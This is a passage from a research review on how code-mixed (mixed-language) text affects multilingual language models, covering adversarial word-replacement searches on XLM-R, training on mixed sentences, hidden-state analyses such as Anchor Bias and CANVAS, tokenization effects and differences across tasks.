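Tan and Joty acknowledge that their aligner makes mistakes and may not preserve meaning. It often paired "the" with 的, a Chinese particle that marks possession. That mistake probably does little damage, but others change which answer is correct.

In one example, the premise is that the girl who can help is across town, and the hypothesis is "There is no one who can help me." The mixed hypothesis, as printed, is "يوجد one who can help me." The Arabic word means "there is", and the word for "not" is missing. The new hypothesis follows from the premise, so XLM-R correctly answers "entailment", but the test counts this as an error.

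Some of the Vietnamese replacements are also wrong. "Everything I say is true" became "Tất I say is true", which contains only half of *tất cả* ("everything"). Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so an aligner can easily cut a word in half. In a sentence about a loan, "interest" became *sự quan tâm*, which means interest in the sense of concern.

Because a search selects replacements that raise the loss, it makes those that mistakenly change the right answer more common in the final text. Suppose that 5% of replacements change the right answer and that a sentence has 14 possible replacements. If these mistakes are independent, 51% of sentences (1 − 0.95¹⁴) have at least one. The true worst-case scores are therefore probably higher than the reported ones. Bilingual speakers could estimate the difference by relabelling a sample of the mixed sentences.

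### Which languages did the most harm?

Tan and Joty ran the search on XLM-R base with 19 embedded languages, one at a time, and gave the results in an appendix. The table shows 11 of the languages.

| Language mixed with English | Training text (GB) | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 278.0 | 54.33 |
| Indonesian | 148.3 | 50.91 |
| Vietnamese | 137.3 | 36.32 |
| German | 66.6 | 55.42 |
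| French | 56.8 | 49.00 |
| Turkish | 20.9 | 55.76 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 42.09 |
| Albanian | 5.4 | 40.13 |
| Filipino | 3.1 | 36.96 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 38.54 |
| Afrikaans | 1.3 | 49.30 |

They conclude that robustness generally depended more on the amount of training text than on the type of language. Across all 19 languages, accuracy correlates with the logarithm of the amount of text at r = 0.53, or 0.85 without Vietnamese and Afrikaans. The relationship looks more like a threshold than a steady slope. Apart from Vietnamese, every language with at least 20 GB of text scored between 48 and 57. Turkish did slightly better than Russian, which has 13 times as much text.

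Afrikaans has the least text of all but scored about as well as French. This may be because Afrikaans is very close to Dutch and fairly close to German and English, so the model could recognise many words it had rarely seen in Afrikaans. Tan and Joty suggest instead that Afrikaans benefits from the large amount of text in other Indo-European languages, but this is less likely because Albanian and Urdu are Indo-European too and did badly.

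Tan and Joty explain the Vietnamese result by noting that the language shares little vocabulary with English, despite using Latin letters, and places adjectives differently. The broken words probably contributed too.

Combining languages makes the amount of training text a worse guide to accuracy. Accuracy was 27.74 with Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish but 12.53 with Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese, although the Asian languages have more than twice as much training text in total. Tan and Joty think similar grammar made the European set easier. The Asian set also contains the two languages that did the most harm on their own, and a search can use those whenever they work best.

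The script mattered too. When the Hindi phrases were in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, XLM-R large's accuracy after the search fell from 61.35 to 41.97. Tan and Joty note that the model's training data included similar romanised text, but evidently not enough to make it robust.

### Did the models rely on shared words?

Tan and Joty think the models relied on words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis instead of comparing what the sentences mean. Replacing a shared word in one sentence removes the match.

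They tested this without any search by putting the whole premise in one language and the whole hypothesis in another. XLM-R base fell from 74.06 to 66.09. This supports their explanation, but the model lost only eight points even though the two sentences shared few words apart from names and numbers, so lost overlap alone is unlikely to explain the fall to 3.53.

In two of the three printed examples, the model's answer changes from contradiction to entailment. This is unexpected if the model treats shared words as a sign of entailment, because removing them should make it choose entailment less often. One of the two is the Arabic mistake. In the other, "There are never any aircraft arriving" became "从来没有 aircraft arriving", where the Chinese still means "never". The model may have relied on the English word "never" as a sign of contradiction.

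Shared words are a more convincing explanation in reading comprehension, where a model can often find the answer by looking for the sentence that resembles the question. On XQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, mixing languages only in the question cut XLM-R large's F1 score from 75.64 to 35.32.

### Training on mixed sentences

The proposed remedy is to include mixed sentences in the training data. Running the search on every training example would be slow, so Tan and Joty replaced phrases at random, using two languages per sentence and giving each phrase a 50% chance of replacement. They favored languages that had appeared more often in successful attacks.

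They also trained a model on the same sentences with full translations but no mixing. The fine-tuning experiment by Mohamed and colleagues lacked this comparison. All scores below are for XLM-R base, and the last three columns come from new searches against each trained model.

| Training | Clean | Premise and hypothesis in different languages | Search with Swahili | Search with Filipino | Search with all 14 languages |
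|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.06 | 66.09 | 38.54 | 36.96 | 3.53 |
| With translations | 77.25 | 72.01 | 50.53 | 44.37 | 7.04 |
| With mixed sentences | 77.10 | 75.46 | 58.58 | 49.14 | 12.63 |

Translations account for more than half of the gain with Swahili and Filipino, but mixing adds another eight points for Swahili and five for Filipino, even though Filipino was not in the task-specific training data. The model also loses less than two points when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages, so it probably relies less on shared words.

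The model still drops from 77.10 on clean examples to 12.63 after a full search, but it scores 50.21 on the mixed sentences from the original attack. Those sentences exploited the old model's weaknesses, and a fresh search finds new weaknesses. A fixed set of difficult sentences can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

### Searches on generative models

Very little work of this kind seems to test the accuracy of generative models. *AdvCodeMix* (2021) attacked sentiment classifiers with altered Hindi-English and Bengali-English text, but those classifiers were older models too. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) discusses mixed-language attacks mainly as a way to bypass safeguards. For stress tests of ordinary ability, it recommends fixed rules, such as replacing every noun.

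Random replacement affects current models much less than a search for the most harmful replacements affected XLM-R. On satire detection, however, Smădu and colleagues found that some models scored over 10% lower with random replacement than with more grammatical mixing. GPT-5 mini's scores varied by at most 5% between methods.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) came a little closer to a worst-case test in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They tested 15 generative models on MMLU exam questions. When they put the question and each of the four options into languages chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, GPT-4's score fell from 81.82 to 68.61.

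Translating only the right option lowered scores the most, whereas translating only one wrong option raised them above the English-only scores. The models apparently avoided whichever option was in a different language. A search that could choose which option to translate would therefore keep choosing the right one, and its result would be a poor measure of how well the model reads French. Chua and colleagues reduced the models' difficulties by fine-tuning them on mixed-language text, even when the text was unrelated to the questions.

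*Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest method to Bumblebee for generative models, but it doesn't mix languages within a question. It pairs an English question with a version in another language and adds the same distracting text to both, translated to match. The text hints at a wrong answer, and the search keeps pairs that models answer correctly in English and wrongly in the other language.

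Adding distracting text without a search produced such a pair for 3.6% of the Chinese questions and 1.8% of the French ones. The search raised these figures to 43.1% and 13.2%. Searching therefore still makes a large difference with newer models, though less in a language that is close to English and has plenty of text online. The results also depend on which model the search targets, as GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 30% on Chinese questions found with other models, but by 58% when the search used GPT-4o itself.

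### English is not always the most robust

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against the idea that familiarity with a language protects a model from disturbed text. If the idea is right, performance should usually drop least in English. However, the paper's attack replaces random words with others from the same language that fit the context, so it neither mixes languages nor searches for the most harmful replacements.

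Besides legal tasks, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 XQuAD questions in each of several languages, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. After the program replaced 30% of the words, the English score fell 21%, from 4.94 to 3.88. Turkish fell 24%, but Thai fell only 13%, from 4.74 to 4.13. That was the highest final score of any language tested, although Thai has far less text online than English.

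The comparison may not be quite fair, because Thai is written without spaces between words and the program may have changed less of its meaning. On XNLI, too, English lost at least 13 points more than Thai, but Gemini answered "neutral" to most of the altered examples. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as falling back on a safe answer. "Neutral" could also be the right answer in many cases, since replacing words in two related sentences can easily make them unrelated.

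English did hold up better elsewhere. When the program inserted random characters into multiple-choice law exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nothing in English and four points in German. On XNLI, Llama 3.2 3B also lost the smallest proportion of its score in English, but it lost more in Spanish and French than in Greek, even though there is much less Greek text online. Llama's clean score was slightly higher in Greek than in Spanish or French, so a floor effect can't explain the smaller loss.

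## What happens inside the model, and why tasks differ

Test scores show how much worse a model does on mixed-language prompts, but not where in the model the problem arises. To find out, several teams have examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model updates at each layer as it reads a prompt. Much of this work began because researchers suspected that models trained mostly on English text process prompts partly in English, whatever language the user writes in.

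### Do models work in English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. The researchers used short prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese, and applied the logit lens at every layer. When the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, no language stood out in the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English version of the answer was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

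Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts, rather than translating the prompt into English, working out the answer and translating it back. In the middle layers, most of the hidden state has little bearing on which word comes next, so it must hold much more than an English word. They suggest that the concepts lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with all languages sharing a representation in the inner layers and language-specific processing in the later ones. It also found that a model can develop the shared representation even when its training data isn't mostly English.

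If a model maps a Korean word and its English translation to the same concept, mixing them should do little harm. Any harm would have to come from the model failing to map a word to the shared concept, making little use of the shared representation, or making mistakes in the last step, when it turns the concept back into words.

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) found that some models use English internally less than others. They gave six Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions, each in a single language. At each layer, they compared the probability of the answer options in that language with that of the same options in English. The smaller models leaned towards English in the middle layers. The larger ones leaned more towards the language of the prompt, and Gemma 2 27B did so from layer 22 onwards.

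Accuracy was generally lower in languages where a model leaned further away from English. On a commonsense test in ten languages, the correlation was about −0.9 for all three Qwen models. It was weaker elsewhere, and one Gemma model had a slight correlation in the opposite direction. A model might lean away from English and score badly in a language because it had seen little text in that language, so these correlations don't show that leaning away from English causes mistakes.

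Lim and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states directly. They took 50 questions in English and in another language, calculated the average difference between the hidden states of the two versions, and added it to the hidden states of new questions. Small models became more accurate when pushed towards English and less accurate when pushed the other way. Larger models gained less. On two of the tests, Qwen 2.5 32B's answers became more consistent with its English ones, but its accuracy could fall.

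This is compatible with the finding in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* that keeping to one latent language matters little, since a model can consistently use a language it handles badly.

### Anchor Bias

Lim and colleagues' prompts don't mix languages. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), a study of encoder models, notes that earlier work had not systematically compared the hidden states of mixed text with those of its single-language versions. Park and colleagues made this comparison for generative models, using CodeMixQA questions that mix English with nine other languages.

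Each question has four versions, like the *Pride and Prejudice* examples: the English original, a mixture with English grammar, a mixture with the other language's grammar, and a full translation. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's hidden states for a mixed question are closer to those for the English original or those for the translation. Their measure, Anchor Bias, takes five steps:

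1. At each layer, average the hidden states of all the tokens in the question, leaving out the instructions around it.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the average for the mixed question and the average for the English original, then do the same with the translation. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Correct each similarity s for the background similarity b, which is the average similarity between unrelated questions: (s − b) / (1 − b).
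4. Subtract the corrected similarity to the translation from the corrected similarity to the English original.
5. Average the results over the upper half of the layers.

A positive score means that the mixed question is closer to English. As an invented example, suppose that at one layer the mixed question has a similarity of 0.95 with the English original and 0.92 with the Korean translation, while unrelated questions average 0.90. The corrected similarities are 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 and 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, so the Anchor Bias is +0.3.

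Without the correction, the difference would be only 0.03, and models would be hard to compare. The actual background similarity ranges from 0.79 in Aya Expanse 8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so nearly any two questions have a high raw similarity in the Qwen model.

### What the scores show

The models had to give a short answer in English, which Park and colleagues scored by token overlap. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

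| | English | Mixed, English grammar | Mixed, other grammar | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten models | 14.8 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.1 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.6 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 11.8 |

The average Anchor Bias was +0.25 for mixtures with English grammar and −0.32 for the others. The models therefore did better on the questions they represented more like English. Larger models also lose points on mixed questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 28.4 in English to 20.8, although Park and colleagues couldn't examine its hidden states.

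Most of the mean scores lie between the two single-language scores, as they would if the models simply read the other language less well. The three Qwen models in the table, however, did worse on the mixture with the other language's grammar than on either the English original or the full translation, which suggests that the mixing itself did harm. Mohamed and colleagues found the same pattern in a few of their comparisons. But the Qwen gaps are only 0.6 to 1.4 points, with about 720 questions per condition, so any one of them could be due to chance. A larger Qwen model also wrote the translations, and its wording may be unusually easy for other Qwen models.

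Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.485 between Anchor Bias and the change in score, across combinations of model and type of mixture. Much of the correlation seems to come from the difference between the two grammars. Among the ten models, the rank correlation is about −0.2 for questions with English grammar and 0.2 for questions with the other grammar, and neither is close to significant. Stronger models have more points to lose, which could hide a modest relationship. Still, whether one model stays closer to English than another is a weak predictor of which will lose more.

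### Grammar or just more English words?

About 59% of the tokens in the mixtures with English grammar are English, compared with 40% in the others. Park and colleagues checked whether this explains the difference in Anchor Bias by keeping only questions with 45% to 55% English tokens. The gap between the two grammars fell from 1.30 to 0.38 in Aya Expanse and from 1.74 to 0.55 in Qwen3.5-9B.

The grammar still had an effect, but the amount of English seems to account for around 70% of the gap. Park and colleagues applied this control to the hidden states but not to the F1 scores, so questions with the other language's grammar may score lower partly because they contain more foreign words.

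They also tested word order on its own, using Korean and three smaller models. On a scale where an English question scores +1 and a Korean one −1, English words in Korean order scored +0.65, and Korean words in English order scored −0.88. Both scores stayed closer to the language of the words, with word order shifting them somewhat towards the other language.

The pattern doesn't depend on English. When Spanish replaced English, the average gap between the two grammars was 0.54 across four models. With Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese, it was between 0.28 and 0.36 in Aya Expanse, compared with 0.52 for English. In the Spanish tests, scores fell from 12.9 in pure Spanish to 9.5 with Spanish grammar and 7.0 with the other language's grammar. But the expected answers were in Spanish, which probably made Spanish the stronger language in most pairs, so these tests can't show whether a shift towards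 a stronger language would help.

Some evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. When a mixed-language question had English grammar, three such models used a set of sub-networks closer to the one they used for the English original. When it had the other language's grammar, the set was closer to the one they used for the translation.

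Toba Batak is the clearest exception to the idea that staying close to English protects a model. Its mixed questions had the highest Anchor Bias of the nine languages with either grammar, yet their scores were among the lowest. Closeness to English probably helps little if the model doesn't understand the Batak words. It may even be a sign that the model has no proper representation of Batak for the question to move towards.

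### Moving the hidden states

To test whether the shift away from English causes errors, Park and colleagues built CANVAS, which changes hidden states while the model reads a question. It first labels each token as English, foreign or neutral. The model then reads the question once, and CANVAS averages the states of the English tokens in each of the last 30% of the layers. On a second reading, it moves the state of each foreign token in those layers towards that average:

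new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × English average

The number α is between 0.05 and 0.75, and it is larger when the question seems further from English. The text of the question doesn't change. One Korean question, which contained the English word "damage", was about the year the Great Fire damaged the Süleymaniye Mosque. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2019 without CANVAS and 1660, the correct year, with it. In another case, CANVAS changed a correct answer of 2018 to 2017.

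CANVAS raised the average F1 on mixed questions across 13 models from 8.79 to 9.61, while moving the states in a random direction raised it only to 8.92. The gain from CANVAS was about 1.3 points for questions with the other language's grammar and 0.25 for those with English grammar, so it helped most where the shift away from English was largest. For the ten models in the main comparison, CANVAS recovered about a quarter of the loss on questions with the other language's grammar.

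This looks like good evidence that the shift causes errors, but a more detailed test on Qwen3-30B-A3B weakens it.

| Change to the hidden states | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.81 |
| Random direction, same size as the real change | 8.18 |
| Towards the English average from an unrelated question | 8.65 |
| CANVAS | 8.75 |

A push of the same size in a random direction produced about 70% of the gain, and English words from an unrelated question produced about 95%. In the 13-model comparison, a random push had barely helped this model (6.93, compared with 6.91). The results may differ because only the later test made the random push the same size as the real one.

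The experiment shows that changing the late-layer states of foreign words affects the answers, but not that most of the benefit comes from moving them towards English. Those states may interfere with the answer in some other way, in which case shifting them in almost any direction might help by weakening them. CANVAS might also work by making the model more likely to answer in English. That is probably not the full explanation, because Qwen3.5-9B still gained 0.4 to 0.5 points when it had to answer in Korean or Spanish, though such small gains are weak evidence.

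The intervention works only in the later layers. When Park and colleagues applied it to the last 90% of the layers in eight models, the average F1 fell from 7.9 to 5.6. Models may need a foreign word's own state early on to process its meaning, and depend on it less afterwards.

CANVAS raised the average score by 2.3 points for Marathi and 1.7 for Korean, but by less than 0.1 for Toba Batak. Moving a word towards English can't supply missing facts or a meaning that the model never worked out. Giving Llama 3.1 8B one retrieved passage raised its F1 on the mixed questions from 5.8 to 19.7, while CANVAS alone raised it to 7.5.

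### Do extra tokens cause the loss?

Tokenizers tend to split words in rarer languages and non-Latin scripts into many small pieces. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with the number of tokens per word for ten models in five subjects, using tests that included many African languages. More tokens per word correlated with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. But the paper notes that languages with little training text also tend to get more tokens per word, so the extra tokens may not be what lowers accuracy.

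One way to separate the two is to split the same text into different tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the text was split randomly, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. The tests were mainly in English.

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages and found larger losses. Random splits lowered scores by about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Most of the loss remained when the new splits had nearly the same number of tokens as the usual ones, so the extra length wasn't the main reason.

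Neither experiment quite answers the question, because both tested models on splits they had rarely or never seen in training. A model that always sees a Bengali word in the same six pieces can learn what those pieces mean together. Ghosh and Jyothi also left Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages out of their main test, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Their result may apply better to romanised text, where an unusual spelling such as *apel* for "apple" can produce pieces the model hasn't seen together.

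*TokEval* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that splitting text into small pieces is bad in itself. More splitting went with worse prediction of text in languages that were part of the training data, but with better prediction when most of the languages were new to the model.

Splitting may matter more for some kinds of text. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at how tokenizers split dates. When models converted times between time zones, more splitting was correlated with lower accuracy in Hausa (r = −0.74) and Arabic (r = −0.54), but hardly at all in English, German or Chinese. This suggests models can cope with awkward splits in languages they know well.

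Hindi helps separate the effect of token count from that of scarce text, because it has plenty of text online but uses many tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that a language's script predicts how much its text is split into tokens better than the amount of text available does. With the Qwen3 tokenizer, Hindi needs over four times as many tokens as English. Yet when Winata and colleagues tested Qwen3 30B on mixed questions, it scored 21.2 with Hindi and 21.1 with Spanish. If the number of tokens caused much of the loss, the model should have scored clearly lower with Hindi.

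### Which tasks should suffer?

The possible causes predict different patterns across tasks, which gives another way to test them.

| Possible cause | Tasks that should suffer most | Tasks that should suffer least |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know an inserted word | Translation from that language; recall, reading and inference that depend on the word | Multiple choice, if the options give away the meaning |
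| Tokens split words badly | Translation and recall involving names, dates or numbers | Multiple choice and inference about ordinary words |
| The model shifts towards a weaker language | Factual recall, with or without answer options | Reading, where the passage supplies the answer; translation into that language |
| Words in two texts no longer match | Reading and inference | Factual recall without a passage |
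| The model answers in the wrong language | Translation, and recall or reading with written answers | Inference and multiple choice, which need only a label |

Word translation provides the clearest evidence about unknown words. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, had two 8-billion-parameter models translate words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens to check whether the right concept appeared in any other language before the final layer. If the concept appeared but the final answer was wrong, the model had understood the word but failed to translate it.

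Aya 23 rarely reached the right concept when the input was in Telugu, which it doesn't officially support, even if it only had to answer in French. When the input was in a language the models handled well and the output was in a low-resource one, they often reached the right concept but failed to produce the word. These production failures made up more than half of all failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama 3.1. An unfamiliar language can therefore lower translation scores whether it is the input or the output.

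Factual recall also depends on recognising names. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) replaced the subject of non-English questions with its English name, so that a Japanese question about the capital of France contained the word "France". Models then recalled more facts, which suggests that mixing languages does not always do harm. The result is consistent with two explanations for the harm it does elsewhere, unknown words and a shift towards a weaker language, because an English name is easier to recognise and may also move the hidden states towards English.

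Unknown words can't explain every loss in accuracy. Qwen 72B lost three or four points on multiple-choice questions when Mohamed and colleagues inserted French or German nouns, although it does nearly as well in those languages as in English. A shift towards a slightly weaker language could cause a small loss like this. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes related work that traced inconsistent factual answers across languages to late layers, where the hidden states move into language-specific regions.

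However, the evidence for a harmful shift is inconsistent. Park and colleagues tested two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and both scored at least two points lower with the other language's grammar than with English grammar. But when Winata and colleagues tested one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, on questions from the same benchmark, it did better with the other language's grammar.

Different scoring methods may explain the disagreement. Park and colleagues compared the words of each answer with an English reference, so a correct name in Korean letters would score zero. Winata and colleagues used a judge model that could accept it. If questions with Korean grammar more often lead to answers in Korean, some of the apparent harm from the grammar comes from answering in the wrong language. Park and colleagues told the models to answer in English, but models don't always follow that instruction.

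Answering in the wrong language can lower a model's scores much more on some tasks than on others. Marwah and colleagues found that when a Hindi sentence preceded the questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on trivia, mostly because it answered in the wrong language, but its multiple-choice scores did not drop significantly. Meng and colleagues likewise found that a document in another language did much more harm when it contained the answer.

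Losing word overlap between the question and the passage seems to hurt newer models less. Tan and Joty attacked older models, and mixing languages in the question alone cut the largest model's reading score by more than half. Qi and colleagues gave generative models a single passage containing the answer, and accuracy was only 2.6 points lower when the passage was in a different language from the question. The comparison is imperfect because Tan and Joty searched for the most harmful mixture. But Qi and colleagues' passages in a different language had almost no words in common with the question, so accuracy should have dropped much more if newer models relied heavily on matching words.

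Multiple choice keeps a model from answering in the wrong language, but it doesn't prevent the other problems. Foreign nouns still lowered scores in the tests by Mohamed and colleagues, where the model often needed those nouns to answer. The format can also introduce a bias, as the models that Chua and colleagues tested tended to avoid an option in a different language.

Many comparisons between tasks therefore also change whether the model needs the foreign text. A fairer test would use the same facts and the same inserted words, once with answer options and once without, and accept correct written answers in any language. If the model still scored lower on questions with the other language's grammar when it only had to choose a letter, answering in the wrong language couldn't be the reason.
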